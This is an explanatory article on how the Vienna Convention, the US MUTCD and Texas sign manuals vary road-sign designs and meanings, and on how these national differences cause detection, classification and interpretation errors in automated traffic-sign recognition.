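# National traffic-sign conventions and machine recognition of road signs

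## What a road sign encodes and how a car reads it

Road signs are panels beside or above a road that warn drivers, give them orders or guide them. Countries fix the look and meaning of their signs by law, but they have borrowed enough from one another that a driver abroad can usually understand them. Traffic-sign recognition is the task of finding signs in camera images and identifying each one by computer. Carmakers use it to show the speed limit on the dashboard, to warn speeding drivers or slow their cars (intelligent speed assistance) and, in self-driving cars, to help decide how the car moves. The software learns from photographs of signs in particular countries, so national differences that a human driver handles easily can cause errors at several points in the process.

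### The layers of a sign

A driver on a European road may meet a white disc with a red border, a red car and a black car side by side inside it, and a small panel with a lorry underneath. The round shape and red border mark a prohibition, even from too far away to make out what is inside. The ground, or background colour, helps to distinguish kinds of sign, with white or yellow for prohibitions and blue for orders such as "turn right". The pictogram, or symbol, shows what is prohibited, here overtaking. The supplementary plate below narrows the rule to lorries; other plates limit a rule to certain hours or give a distance. Many signs also carry words or digits, and on a speed-limit sign only the digits show the limit.

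Kim, Henson and colleagues (2020), in *Accelerating Road Sign Ground Truth Construction with Knowledge Graph and Machine Learning*, turned these layers into a formal vocabulary for the people who label sign photographs at Bosch, the car-parts maker. It has 11 plate shapes, 9 shapes printed on the plate and 11 colours, with separate entries for foreground, background and border, as well as categories for icons and text. Entering a sign's visible features narrows the candidates from 845 to about nine on average. Online workers who described official sign drawings for the project were right about 98% of the time on most questions about shape, icon and text, but 35% of their answers about units and variable parts were wrong. A US sign that reads SPEED LIMIT 30, for example, means 30 miles per hour but doesn't show the unit.

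Three written systems dominate. The 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Signs and Signals shapes the signs of most of Europe and many countries beyond it. The United Nations' treaty record, *Convention on Road Signs and Signals*, lists 75 parties. A country can use the Convention's designs without joining the treaty; Kim and colleagues count China as a user of the Vienna system, though it is not a party. The United States follows the Manual on Uniform Traffic Control Devices (MUTCD), which relies more on words. According to OpenStreetMap Wiki's *Vienna Convention on Road Signs and Signals*, the MUTCD also underlies the standards of many countries outside the Convention. South Africa, Botswana, Zambia and several of their neighbours draw on a manual from the Southern African Development Community (SADC). All three systems have many national variants.

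The Convention makes the logic of the layers explicit. In the text that Estonia's official gazette publishes, Riigi Teataja's *Convention on Road Signs and Signals* (1968), Article 8 gives each class of sign its characteristic shapes and colours and prefers symbols to inscriptions wherever possible. (That text includes amendments up to 2006. A further revision, which renumbers the signs, was due to take effect on 12 November 2026, according to *Upcoming overhaul of the Vienna Convention on Road Signs and Signals*, a post on the OpenStreetMap forum.)

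### From camera frame to rule

The process starts with a camera behind the windscreen, which typically captures about 30 frames a second. *Multi-Modal Traffic Sign Detection with Semantic Attributes for Autonomous Driving* (Lazar, Sridhar and colleagues, 2026) puts the size of a sign 200 metres away at about ten pixels by ten. At that size the pictogram is too blurred to make out, so the system has to rely on the sign's outline and main colours, or sometimes on the outline alone in night or grey-scale images.

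Next, the software detects signs by drawing a box around each region that is likely to contain one. *Traffic Sign Recognition for Autonomous Driving Using Branched YOLOv2 and Geometric Features* (2026) describes a system that locates and classifies signs in one step. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Mishra, Tailor and Lone (2026) use a detector only to locate signs and a separate classifier to identify them from the cropped boxes. In both designs, detection relies on shape, border and colour, all of which change when a country puts its warnings on a yellow diamond instead of a red-bordered triangle.

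Lazar and colleagues at the chip maker Qualcomm trained a detector on images from 14 European countries. They scored it by average precision, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when a detector finds more of the signs, draws tighter boxes around them and raises fewer false alarms. The detector scored 0.55 on images from the same collection and 0.38 on Qualcomm's own images, which span more than 60 countries. Further training on the Qualcomm images raised the second score to 0.65. The sensors were identical, so the team attributes the drop to the data. But the two collections differ in more than geography, and foreign sign designs account for an unknown part of the drop. To address it, the team added lidar, a laser sensor that measures distance and reflection, because signs nearly everywhere are flat, reflective and mounted at similar heights, whatever their colours. This raised the score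 from 0.62 to 0.65.

Classification depends mostly on the pictogram, together with the border and background around it. For an image crop *x*, the classifier computes a probability P(*c* | *x*) for each class *c* on a fixed list of sign classes and outputs the class with the highest probability. The probabilities over the list add up to one, so a sign that is not on the list still receives a label from it. There is no agreement on how long the list should be. *Traffic Sign Recognition in Autonomous Driving* (Zhao, Qi and colleagues, 2026) compares collections with between 8 classes and the 454 in its own; a widely used German collection has 43. The lists also divide signs differently. Kim and colleagues found that a large Chinese collection treats a 60 km/h limit for lorries as a single class, while the German scheme files it under both lorry signs and speed limits. Redrawing a pictogram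 can cause a classifier to assign a familiar sign to a neighbouring class.

A system has to read digits and words in a separate step, unless its list of signs has one class per number ("limit 50", "limit 60") and so treats the digits as part of the picture. The Qualcomm system first sorts signs into readable, unreadable and seen from behind, and gives the readable ones priority for text recognition. Text recognition depends on the script, the language and the unit, so training a system to read a bare number in a red ring does not teach it to read a white rectangle with two English words above the number.

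The same sign appears in many successive frames, and tracking links them so that the system can combine its guesses. In the design of Mishra and colleagues, which runs on a small computer in the car, a label becomes fixed once it has appeared in at least three of the last five observations with high enough average confidence. After that, only stronger evidence for another label can replace it. On video of dense Indian traffic, this raised the share of signs with the right label from 64.75% to 75.33%. Tracking uses only the sign's position and the labels from earlier steps, not any particular layer of the sign. Voting can therefore cancel intermittent errors, such as those from blur or a passing headlight, but it can't correct an error that repeats in every frame, as is liable to happen with an unfamiliar pictogram.

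Many systems then combine the camera's result with a digital map, as carmakers also do to meet European law. The map can supply a sign that the camera missed, and it includes information that isn't on any sign, such as the type of road. But some maps are themselves built from what car cameras detect. *Assessing the Impact of Fleet Size on Crowdsourced Mapping* (2026) simulates a fleet that builds a map from its own detections. The simulation drops signs at random to represent poor light and views blocked by lorries or foliage, and it randomly changes some signs to another valid type. These random changes model the effects of dirt and bad weather fairly well, but they are a poor model of an unfamiliar national variant. Cars with the same software would all tend to misread that variant in the same way, so a larger fleet would not correct the error.

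The last step is to apply the rule to the right road, lane and vehicle. This depends on the supplementary plate, the sign's position and law that the sign does not show. The Convention text in Riigi Teataja lets authorities limit a sign to one lane, for example by hanging it above that lane, and to certain road users by adding a plate. The Qualcomm system discards signs seen from behind, signs more than 100 metres ahead (about 3.3 seconds at 108 km/h) and signs too far from the drivable lanes on its map. Another classifier then determines whether the sign's content, such as a limit for one lane, applies to the car's path. The system also checks whether a sign is part of a larger board, since a speed-limit disc on a border board may only illustrate one of the country's general limits.

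### Four kinds of error

A recognition system can fail on the no-overtaking disc with the lorry plate in four ways. If a bus hides the disc and the system never finds it, it is a missed sign. If the system finds the disc but labels it "no entry for motor vehicles", it is a misclassified sign. If the classifier's list has no entry for "no overtaking", the disc is a sign with no class in the list, and any class it gets is wrong. If the system labels the disc correctly but ignores the plate and forbids a passenger car to overtake, it makes an interpretation error, which means it identifies the sign correctly but gets the rule, place or duration wrong.

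These errors need different fixes. More photographs of no-overtaking signs may correct a misclassification, but if a sign has no class, somebody has to add one or train the system to decline to answer. Interpretation errors are harder still to correct, because a test that only compares labels counts them as successes.

Mishra and colleagues drove past signs unlike those in their system's training images. Some were known types in unfamiliar shapes, materials or lettering; others were missing from the 41-class list. Compared with dense city traffic, the detection score fell from 73 to 59 out of 100, and the share of signs labelled correctly fell from 75% to 37%. The system still detected most of the signs but mislabelled many of them, often with high confidence. Because both groups of signs were scored together, the results don't show how much a longer class list would help.

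### Zone signs and implicit speed limits

Two kinds of rule are easy to misinterpret even when every sign is clearly visible. A zone sign sets a rule that applies throughout an area until an end sign. If a driver enters a 30 km/h zone and turns at the first junction, the limit is still 30, even if no sign on the new street shows it. An ordinary prohibition, under Article 13 of the Convention as published in Riigi Teataja, applies only until a contrary sign or, if there is none, the next intersection. Software that treats the zone sign as an ordinary limit will therefore wrongly end the 30 km/h limit at the first junction. A sign's position can also extend its rule. Under the same article, a regulatory sign at the entrance to a built-up area applies throughout that area unless other signs provide otherwise.

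An implicit speed limit is not shown as a number on any sign. In Germany, a yellow board with a town's name marks the start of the built-up area, where the law sets a limit of 50 km/h unless signs state otherwise. The system must recognise the board as a boundary, whatever name it carries, apply the national rule, and keep that limit until the board at the far end. Finland marks built-up areas with symbols, under a reservation reproduced in the United Nations record. A Finnish sign that matches one of the Convention's town boards only names the place, so a car could classify it correctly and still get the limit wrong.

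### Accuracy, precision and recall

Researchers measure a classifier's performance with a few standard ratios. Suppose a classifier examines 100 sign images, 10 of which show "no overtaking". It labels 12 images "no overtaking", 8 of them correctly. That makes 8 true positives (TP), 4 false positives (FP), 2 false negatives (FN), which are the no-overtaking signs it missed, and 86 true negatives (TN).

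- Precision = TP / (TP + FP) = 8/12, or 0.67: how often a report is right.
- Recall = TP / (TP + FN) = 8/10, or 0.80: how many of the real ones it catches.
- Accuracy = (TP + TN) / all = 94/100, or 0.94: how often it is right overall.

Accuracy overstates how well a system performs when the sign in question is rare. A classifier that never reported "no overtaking" would have an accuracy of 0.90 here but a recall of zero. With many classes, accuracy usually means the share of signs labelled correctly, so common signs dominate it.

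The choice of test images matters at least as much as the choice of ratio. Mishra and colleagues tested three published systems that had done well on selected still images on the continuous video the stills came from. Detection scores fell by 20 to 30 points, with one system dropping from 94 to 66. The stills left out the frames with severe glare or blur, conditions that a car encounters on the road.

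A system that does well at one step may also do poorly at the next. Lazar and colleagues report that their system missed only 0.49% of signs over more than 2,500 hours of driving, a recall above 0.99, although its recall was 0.74 on a separate sample of difficult scenes. One simple rule for deciding which signs applied to the car was to count any sign within five metres of a lane. It had a recall of 0.89 and a precision of 0.54. Also requiring the sign to lie inside an area drawn around the lanes raised precision to 0.64 without changing recall. About 36 of every hundred signs that this stricter rule marked as relevant therefore did not apply to the car.

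## The Vienna Convention and the alternatives it permits

Governments began to standardise road signs early in the twentieth century. UNECE, the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe, traces the effort from a 1909 Paris convention on motor traffic, through a 1931 Geneva convention on signs, to a 1949 United Nations protocol. By 1964 the protocol needed larger changes than its amendment procedure allowed, and in the autumn of 1968 a conference met in Vienna to replace it. Thirty-one countries signed the Convention on Road Signs and Signals on 8 November 1968, the day the conference closed. It came into force on 6 June 1978. The convention had 56 parties in July 2007, and the United Nations' treaty record now lists 75. Spain and the United Kingdom signed it in 1968 but have never ratified it.

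A completely revised text of the Convention, proposed by Lithuania and Luxembourg, took effect on 12 November 2026, according to *Amendments to the 1968 Convention on Road Signs and Signals* in Verdragenbank, the Dutch government's treaty database. Under the procedure set out in the United Nations' *Proposal of Amendments to the Convention* (2025), an amendment passes unless at least a third of the parties object within twelve months. The Convention has 75 parties, so blocking the revision would have taken 25 objections. The United Nations' *Acceptation d'amendements à la Convention* (2026) lists two objectors, Chile and the Netherlands, and the old text continues to apply to them. The Netherlands objected only because domestic approval takes longer than a year.

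Parties have 15 years to replace signs that no longer conform, which gives most of them until November 2041. In the meantime, they may keep old signs beside new ones, so a recognition system has to handle designs from both the old and new texts of the convention.

### Shapes and colours in Annex 1

Annex 1 of the Convention sorts signs into eight sections. Tractatenblad's *Verdrag inzake verkeerstekens* (2026), in the Dutch treaty series, prints the new text in English, with these shapes and colours:

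| Section | Shape | Colours |
|---|---|---|
| A. Danger warnings | Triangle with its point up, or diamond | Triangle: white or yellow ground, red border. Diamond: yellow ground, thin black or dark blue rim |
| B. Priority signs | Varies by sign | Give way: white or yellow triangle, point down, red border. Stop: red octagon, white word. Priority road: white diamond with a yellow centre and black rim |
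| C. Prohibitions and restrictions | Circle | White or yellow ground, wide red border; blue ground for most parking bans |
| D. Mandatory signs | Circle | Blue ground, white symbol |
| E. Special regulations, such as motorways, zones and built-up areas | Square or rectangle | Usually a light symbol on blue, or a dark symbol on a light ground |
| F. Facilities and services | Square or rectangle | Blue or green, with the symbol in a white square |
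| G. Other information, such as directions | Rectangle, sometimes ending in an arrowhead | Light on dark or dark on light; little or no red |
| H. Additional panels (supplementary plates) | Panel below the main sign | Dark on white or yellow; also white on blue or green under some signs |

The most important priority signs have their own shapes, so a driver can recognise a stop sign even when snow covers its face.

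A detector trained in Europe, where warning signs are triangles, could mistake a distant diamond-shaped warning sign for the priority-road sign, which gives traffic on that road priority. Both signs are diamonds with a lot of yellow, and little else is visible from far away.

### The choices open to a country

For danger warnings, a country chooses between two models. Model Aa, which the new text calls model one, is a triangle with a red border. Model Ab, now model two, is a yellow diamond. Both carry black or dark blue pictograms.

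The warning triangle's background may be white or yellow. Most European countries use white, but Sweden, Finland and Poland use yellow, which people in the Nordic countries usually explain by the need to stand out against snow. Sweden and Finland also use yellow backgrounds for prohibition signs, but Poland uses white. The old Article 5 required each party to use one sign and one symbol throughout its territory where the treaty offered several, but it didn't mention colour. The new article extends the rule to colour but allows different choices for permanent and temporary signs. France and Italy already use yellow backgrounds for warnings at roadworks and white for permanent warnings, so a recognition system has to handle both versions within a single country. The article also lists warnings and prohibitions together, so on a strict reading Poland would have to give them the same background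 colour by 2041.

The old text had two stop signs, a red octagon (model B, 2a) and a red-bordered circle with a downward-pointing triangle inside it (model B, 2b). The new text keeps only the octagon, which may still read "STOP" or the equivalent in the national language. According to *Upcoming overhaul of the Vienna Convention on Road Signs and Signals*, the change affects Cuba and Pakistan.

The Convention also let countries put mandatory signs on a white disc with a red rim instead of a blue disc, as much of Latin America does. The new text allows only blue, but Chile, one of the few Latin American parties, has rejected it. The red rim may be the most dangerous option in the treaty for machine recognition, because it otherwise marks a prohibition. Under this option, a black arrow pointing right inside a red ring means drivers must turn right, while the Convention's "no right turn" sign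 is the same except for a red bar across the arrow. A classifier trained only on European signs may well choose "no right turn" as the closest match for the mandatory sign, and so report roughly the opposite of the rule.

The Convention still allows most of its earlier options for prohibitory signs. The background may be white or yellow. A red bar across the pictogram is optional on the no-overtaking sign and on signs that ban a type of vehicle, such as lorries or bicycles. There are two models of the no-entry sign. The no-parking sign may be the usual blue disc or a crossed-out letter on a white or yellow background. Speed limits are in the country's usual unit, which the sign may show or omit.

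The annex also allows motorway signs to be blue or green. The sign at the start of a built-up area may show the town's name, a symbol of buildings or both, so a system needs to recognise both text and symbols to find every built-up area.

### Redrawn pictograms and added words

Article 8 lets a country redraw a prescribed symbol as long as "the modifications made shall not alter their essential characteristics". The treaty's definitions don't cover "essential characteristics", so each government decides what they are. The annex requires animal warning signs to vary locally. The silhouette must show the domestic or wild animal that drivers most often encounter, and it may face either way.

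How much change Article 8 allows isn't clear even to the countries that proposed the new text. Lithuania accepted the text with a reservation, reproduced in Verdragenbank's *Convention on Road Signs and Signals*, that allows a modern train on the warning sign for a level crossing without gates. If a modern train preserves the essential characteristics of the old one, Lithuania didn't need the reservation, but it apparently preferred not to rely on Article 8. For a classifier, replacing a steam engine with a modern train changes most of the picture inside the border, whether or not Article 8 permits it.

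Article 3 also allows a country to design a sign for a rule or danger that has none in the Convention, provided that the new sign fits the system and doesn't reuse a symbol that already has another meaning. Countries don't have to adopt every sign, and under the same article they should use only the types they strictly need. A class list taken from Annex 1 would therefore include signs that a given country never uses and omit some that it does use.

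The treaty favours pictograms but permits words. An authority may explain a sign on a supplementary plate, or on the sign itself if the words don't make it harder to understand for drivers who can't read them. The words must be in a national language, so the language of supplementary plates can differ between parties. A country may add other languages, in particular the official languages of the United Nations. Direction signs and other signs in section G may carry at most two languages, and must include a Latin transliteration where the country doesn't use the Latin alphabet.

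The Convention also lets electronic signs show light symbols on a dark background instead of dark symbols on a light one, but any red in the symbol or border must stay red. The Netherlands has a reservation to the requirement to keep the red and uses electronic prohibitory signs without a red border. A detector that looks for red rings may miss these signs.

### What governments declare

Under Article 46(2), each state that joins must notify the United Nations of the warning model it has chosen. The old text also required it to name its stop sign. Albania joined in February 2004 and the following month declared model Aa for warning signs and model B, 2a for stop signs. Andorra joined in September 2024 and declared the same models in January 2025.

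Austria's entry in Verdragenbank lists three reservations from 1981 but no choice of models. In one reservation, Austria undertakes to announce stop sign B, 2a in advance with a give-way sign and a plate bearing the word "STOP" and the distance. The Convention later adopted this arrangement. The reservation implies that Austria uses the octagonal B, 2a, but the entry doesn't show which warning-sign model it uses. The other two reservations allow a flashing green traffic light and set aside the Convention's bus-stop and tram-stop signs.

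A missing entry in the database doesn't prove that a state failed to give notice of its choice of models. Belarus and Ukraine have no choice listed either, yet a footnote in Tractatenblad (1997) records that both chose Aa and B, 2a. The database lists a warning-sign model for thirteen states, all of which chose the triangle. Chile, whose warning signs are yellow diamonds, has no warning-sign model there. The Netherlands declared stop sign B, 2b, although Dutch stop signs are red octagons.

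The declaration procedure doesn't cover background colour, though Liberia volunteered that its triangles are white. A developer who relied on these declarations would not learn that Sweden, Finland and Poland use yellow warning signs, and would expect a stop sign design that the Netherlands doesn't use.

Reservations can also change what a sign means without changing how it looks, which can cause interpretation errors. In Finland, a disc showing a car and a motorcycle bans all power-driven vehicles, including lorries, whereas under the Convention it bans only the types shown. The Swiss no-overtaking sign still allows drivers to pass motor vehicles with a maximum speed of 30 km/h. Switzerland also reserves the right to attach a 20 km/h limit to its residential-area sign. It reserves the same right to let a speed limit marked as general for a built-up area continue past an intersection without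 a repeat sign.

### The European Agreement of 1971

European governments wanted less variety among themselves. A UNECE committee approved a supplementary agreement on 1 May 1971. It came into force on 3 August 1979 and had 29 parties by July 2007. Tractatenblad's *Europese Overeenkomst tot aanvulling van het Verdrag inzake verkeerstekens* (2026) sets many of its original provisions beside proposed replacements, so it's possible to see which choices the Agreement removed:

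- Warnings must be triangles.
- Stop signs must be octagons.
- Only one of the two no-entry signs is available.
- Signs that ban types of vehicle, and the no-overtaking sign, must leave out the red bar.
- Parking signs must use the letter P.
- The original wording also selected one drawing for a steep descent and one for a pedestrian crossing.

The Agreement is stricter about words as well. It originally allowed explanatory words for ten years, and after that only in exceptional circumstances.

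Some of these restrictions are now unnecessary. The revised Convention requires the octagon and has only one model each for the descent and pedestrian-crossing warnings, so the amendments to the Agreement delete those clauses. As of May 2026, Verdragenbank's *Amendments to the European Agreement Supplementing the 1968 Convention on Road Signs* gave no date for their entry into force. The triangle and the omission of the red bar remain specifically European obligations.

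European signs can still differ under either version of the Agreement. Each country chooses the ground colour, so a Swedish and a German warning sign can have the same outline and border but a different colour inside. Article 8 also lets each country redraw its pictograms. A classifier trained in one country can therefore rely on the shape of a warning sign in another, but not on its ground colour or pictogram.

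### Counting the versions of one warning

The treaty permits three combinations of shape and ground colour for the sign that warns of domestic animals crossing the road: a white triangle, a yellow triangle and a yellow diamond. A white diamond is not permitted.

Now add national pictograms. Suppose that some countries show a cow, others a sheep and others a camel, and that each animal exists in two national drawings. Each drawing may face left or right. The total is

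3 frames × 3 animals × 2 drawings × 2 directions = 36 appearances.

If the pictogram can be black or dark blue, the number doubles from 36 to 72. The European Agreement removes the diamond, which reduces the 36 to 24.

These totals are upper limits. A country uses one frame for its permanent warnings, and many of the combinations won't exist anywhere. But a developer who sells cars in dozens of countries has to find out which combinations exist, and the declarations to the United Nations don't contain that information.

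The no-overtaking disc has no diamond version, but it can vary in three other ways. The background can be white or yellow, the red bar is optional, and countries that drive on the left reverse the cars. These options allow eight versions, or four under the European Agreement, not counting differences in how the cars are drawn.

The simplest way to fit the 36 animal warnings into a classifier's list is to use a single class, "domestic animals", since a car should respond to all of them in the same way. The classifier then has to learn that a camel in a yellow diamond and a cow in a white triangle belong to the same class. If its training photographs contain only white triangles, it may treat the white ground and red border as part of what identifies the sign. It could then assign a yellow diamond to whatever other class looks closest.

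The opposite approach is to give each appearance its own class and use a table to map all 36 to one meaning. Every class is then visually uniform but has fewer photographs. A collection with 720 pictures of the warning would average 20 per class, and some classes would probably have none. Each new country could also require new classes and retraining.

A third approach is to recognise the layers separately, much as Bosch's labelling vocabulary does. A system with separate outputs for the frame, the drawing and the direction needs 3 + 6 + 2 = 11 outputs rather than 36 classes. It could, in principle, recognise a familiar drawing of a cow in a frame where it has never seen one. An unfamiliar drawing would still be a problem. Researchers have used Austrian and German signs to measure how much small redrawings affect recognition.

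The treaty also affects a common way of enlarging a small training set, which is to add mirror images of the photographs. This is harmless for a sign showing a cow, which may face either way, but wrong for a left-bend warning, because mirroring turns it into a right-bend warning.

### The case for flexibility

By 1968, countries had already put up triangular or diamond-shaped warning signs in large numbers, and a treaty that allowed only one shape would have required countries using the other to replace them all. By offering both, the Convention let a country join, keep its existing shape and bring the rest of its signs into line over 15 years. Its parties range from Chile to Vietnam, and countries outside the treaty have borrowed its designs, which suggests that the compromise worked. The variation causes human drivers little difficulty, since someone who knows a white triangle with a cow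 will probably understand a yellow one.

Chile's objections to the new text support leaving some choices to governments. Chile argued that a thicker arrow on the sign for priority on a narrow road helps drivers see who must give way, and that a weight limit is clearer on a separate sign, especially before a bridge. It saw no technical reason to remove the Red Crescent from the first-aid sign. It also complained that UNECE, of which it isn't a member, had discussed the text at length without inviting it to the technical talks. The text that Verdragenbank reproduces includes no measurements to support the points about arrows and weight limits. The complaint about procedure is stronger, because the process brought a worldwide treaty closer to Europe's preferences while excluding some of the treaty's parties.

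Uniformity also takes a long time. According to the United Nations' *Proposal for amendments to Annex 1 and 3* (2021), the expert group behind the revision examined how 36 parties applied the treaty, found inconsistencies in the treaty texts themselves, and adopted its final report in June 2019. Most parties have until November 2041 to replace their old signs, more than 22 years after that report. Cars on sale today will have to read the old designs for most or all of their working lives.

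Some of the permitted choices are harder for a machine to handle than others. The Convention publicly lists the few options for shape (triangle or diamond), color (white or yellow) and whether a sign has a bar, so a developer can collect or generate examples of each. It also lets countries redraw pictograms, but doesn't list the possible variations. The revision removed the second stop sign and the red-rimmed mandatory sign, both of which a developer could have anticipated from the text, but left unchanged the sentence about "essential characteristics" that allows pictograms to be redrawn.

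## The United States manual and signs made of words

The United States isn't a party to the Vienna Convention. Its own manual, the MUTCD, first appeared in 1935, 33 years before the Convention. The Federal Highway Administration (FHWA) publishes the manual, and the current version is the *MUTCD 11th Edition* (2023). Besides signs, it covers signals and road markings, and one part deals with automated vehicles.

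The two systems share some of their most important signs, such as the red octagon for "stop" and the downward-pointing triangle with a red border for "give way" ("yield" in American English). They differ most on prohibitions and orders. The Convention puts these on red-rimmed or blue discs, while the American manual puts most of them in black words on a white rectangle.

### Shapes and colours

FHWA sorts signs by function. Regulatory signs give notice of laws, warning signs point out conditions that a driver might not notice, and guide signs show routes, destinations and services. The manual then assigns shapes:

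| Shape | Use |
|---|---|
| Octagon | Stop |
| Triangle, point down | Yield |
| Circle | Railway crossing ahead |
| Pennant pointing right | No-passing zone |
| Pentagon, point up | School signs and county route markers |
| Two crossed boards | Railway crossing |
| Trapezoid | Some signs for recreation areas and national forest routes |
| Diamond | Warnings |
| Rectangle or square | Regulatory signs, guide signs and some warnings |

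No other sign may use the first seven shapes. A European system is most likely to misread the circle, because a disc marks an order in Europe but warns of a railway crossing in the United States. Some American prohibition signs include a red circle. "No right turn", for example, has a red ring and a diagonal bar on a white square. The United States adopted the "do not enter" sign from the Convention in 1971, but put its red disc on a white square and added the words.

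Colour distinguishes signs that share a shape. Ordinary regulatory signs are black on white, with red for stop, yield and many prohibitions. Warning signs are black on yellow, roadworks signs black on orange, and school signs black on fluorescent yellow-green. Direction signs have white lettering on green, service signs white on blue, and recreation signs white on brown. FHWA lets road authorities replace standard red, yellow, green or orange with a fluorescent version, so two signs with the same warning can look noticeably different in a photograph.

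The yellow diamond, which the Vienna Convention also permits, usually carries a black pictogram and sometimes words. A detector trained only on European triangles will not have learned its outline. Unlike the white rectangle, however, the diamond is colourful and looks different from most other things beside a road.

### What the manual allows in words

American officials once planned to use far fewer words on signs. The 1971 edition, influenced by the Convention, called for a quick change to symbols. Some of the new symbols failed, including one for a lane that ends, which looked to drivers like a milk bottle. The 1978 edition dropped the preference for a rapid change.

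Under the present rules, a symbol must be "unmistakably similar" to the approved drawing or its mirror image, and a state that wants a new symbol must go through a formal experiment. An authority generally can't substitute words where the standard sign uses a symbol. The rules for words are much looser. If engineers judge that drivers need to know about a special regulation or hazard, a state or local agency may write a new word sign without an experiment, provided it has the shape and colour of standard signs with the same function. FHWA concedes that drivers might not understand some of these signs and suggests that agencies may want to test them.

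This is nearly the opposite of the Convention, which lets each country redraw its pictograms and treats words as a supplement. A classifier trained on signs from one American state should therefore recognise the symbols used in another, but no fixed list of classes can include every word sign. A new word sign has a familiar shape and colours, but the classifier has no class for it.

A system that reads a sign's text doesn't need a separate class for each sign, and several of the manual's rules make the text easier to read. Apart from place and street names, most messages are in capitals. The letters come from standard alphabets that sign makers may not stretch or compress. Signs use standard wording wherever it exists, and little punctuation. FHWA provides for a second language only on signs that drivers can't readily see.

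A driver or camera must be closer to a sign to read its text than to recognize its shape or colour. FHWA recommends at least one inch of letter height for every 30 feet of reading distance, so four-inch letters are legible at 120 feet, which a car at 45 mph covers in 1.8 seconds. A camera with a narrow field of view may read text from farther away than the human eye that the ratio assumes, but it still can't read the words as early as it can detect the outline. The software must then turn the words into a rule, and a phrase such as LEFT LANE FOR PASSING ONLY takes more interpretation than a number.

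### The speed limit sign and its look-alikes

The standard speed limit sign is an upright white rectangle with the words SPEED LIMIT above a number, all in black. The number, in miles per hour, is a multiple of five. The sign is at least 24 inches wide and 30 inches high on an ordinary two-lane road, and 48 by 60 inches on a freeway.

Many other signs fit the same description. In FHWA's size table for regulatory signs, DO NOT PASS, PASS WITH CARE, STAY IN LANE and SLOWER TRAFFIC KEEP RIGHT are all 24 by 30 inches on a two-lane road and 48 by 60 on a freeway. From a distance, only the pattern of black marks distinguishes them from a speed limit sign.

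The signs that contain numbers are a harder problem, because a system can read the digits perfectly and still misunderstand them:

| Sign | Usual appearance | Meaning of the number |
|---|---|---|
| Speed limit | Black on white, with the words SPEED LIMIT | Legal maximum |
| Advisory speed plaque | Black on yellow, below a warning sign | Recommended speed for a hazard such as a bend |
| Minimum speed plaque | Black on white, below a speed limit sign | Slowest legal speed |
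| Truck, bus or weight-class plaque | Black on white, below a speed limit sign | Maximum for those vehicles |
| Night plaque | White on black, with or below a speed limit sign | Maximum after dark |
| Fine plaque | Black on white, below another sign | A penalty in dollars |
| Speed feedback plaque | Changing digits below a speed limit sign | The approaching driver's own speed |

The advisory plaque is the easiest of these to tell from a speed limit sign because it is yellow and hangs below a diamond-shaped warning sign. FHWA advises authorities not to use a speed limit sign to give an advisory speed. A system that ignores the colour may treat the 35 on a plaque before a bend as the limit for the whole road and keep the car at 35 long after the bend.

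Minimum and truck limits are also hard for a program to interpret on American signs. The Convention shows a minimum speed on a blue disc, so a European system can tell it from a maximum by colour. An American system has to read the word MINIMUM or work out how the panels relate to one another. FHWA recommends no more than three limits on one sign or group of signs, but a program can read all three numbers correctly and still apply the wrong one. If a post shows 70 mph for all traffic, 65 for trucks and a minimum of 45, a program that takes the lowest number as the limit will hold a car at 45 when it may travel at up to 70. A program that takes the highest will be right for the car but will let a truck go 5 mph too fast.

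Software can also misjudge where a speed limit applies and where it ends. American authorities mark the end of a limit by posting the next one, and FHWA recommends reminder signs after major intersections but doesn't require them everywhere. Software that follows the Convention's default, under which prohibitions lapse at the next intersection, would therefore drop an American limit too early. American zone signs also depend on words. A city can put a CITYWIDE plaque above the speed limit sign and an UNLESS OTHERWISE POSTED plaque below it, and post the group only on streets that lead into the city. A car that reads only the speed limit sign would record the right number but wouldn't record that the limit covers every city street without its own sign.

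The United States also has implicit limits. State law sets maximum speeds for classes of road such as freeways and city streets, and authorities post these limits at the state border and, where appropriate, at city boundaries. A car's software may therefore have to identify which state the car is in to determine the limit on an unsigned road.

### State manuals and "substantial conformance"

A state can adopt the national manual as it stands, adopt it with a supplement, or write its own. Federal rules require supplements and state manuals to be in "substantial conformance" with the national text and give states two years to adopt a new edition.

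The meaning of that phrase depends on how FHWA classifies the manual's statements. A Standard is mandatory and uses "shall". Guidance is a recommendation ("should"), an Option is a permission ("may"), and Support is only information. To conform, a state must follow every Standard. It must also include the Guidance unless it can justify leaving some out by engineering judgement, a documented study or a conflicting state law. It may add signs and rules of its own.

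Texas writes its own manual, and the latest edition took effect on 18 January 2026. *2025 Texas Manual on Uniform Traffic Control Devices List of Changes* (Villarreal, 2025) explains how the state handled known mistakes in the federal text. Texas corrected those in Guidance, Options and Support but left those in Standards unchanged, because FHWA had advised that this would preserve substantial conformance.

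Texas still made many changes to the national manual. The regulatory chapter of the Texas Department of Transportation's *TMUTCD 2025* (2025) deletes the plaques for truck, bus and night speed limits and the signs for higher fines. It adds word signs that the national manual lacks, among them LEFT LANE FOR PASSING ONLY, DO NOT CROSS DOUBLE WHITE LINE and ALL TRAFFIC MUST EXIT. Texas gives the weight limit for its truck turn ban in pounds, while the national manual uses tons. The national manual offers both "yield here to pedestrians" and "stop here for pedestrians", but Texas keeps only the second, to match its own traffic law.

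The deletions make Texas a little simpler for a developer than the country as a whole, but a car sold nationally still has to interpret a truck limit in another state. The additions are harder to prepare for. They follow the national code of shapes and colours, so a detector should find them about as easily as any other white rectangle, but a classifier whose classes came from the national manual would have no class for them.

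### The red-bordered speed limit signs of Texas

Texas also puts a thick red border around the ordinary white rectangle of some speed limit signs, which makes them look slightly European. In the October article *If You've Seen A Speed Limit Sign With A Red Border*, Smith (2026) told drivers that the border carries no higher penalty and serves as a last warning that a lower limit begins there. Smith also wrote that the signs appear at accident black spots and "at any point on the road".

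The state's own instructions are narrower. The design sheet in TxDOT's *Standard Highway Sign Designs for Texas* (2021) permits the red border only on the first sign with a lower limit, and only where drivers have been going too fast. If the limit drops from 70 to 55 mph at the edge of a town, only the first 55 mph sign may have the border. Before using the border, the local office should try replacing the old REDUCED SPEED AHEAD sign with a fluorescent yellow one.

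Jalopnik's *Why Do Some Speed Limit Signs In Texas Have A Red Border?* describes three escalating steps: the old black-and-white advance sign, the yellow advance sign, and then a red border on the speed limit sign. This sequence fits the design sheet for older roads. But according to TxDOT's *Speed Limit Sign*, the yellow sign is already the standard advance notice, so a newly signed road would start at the second step.

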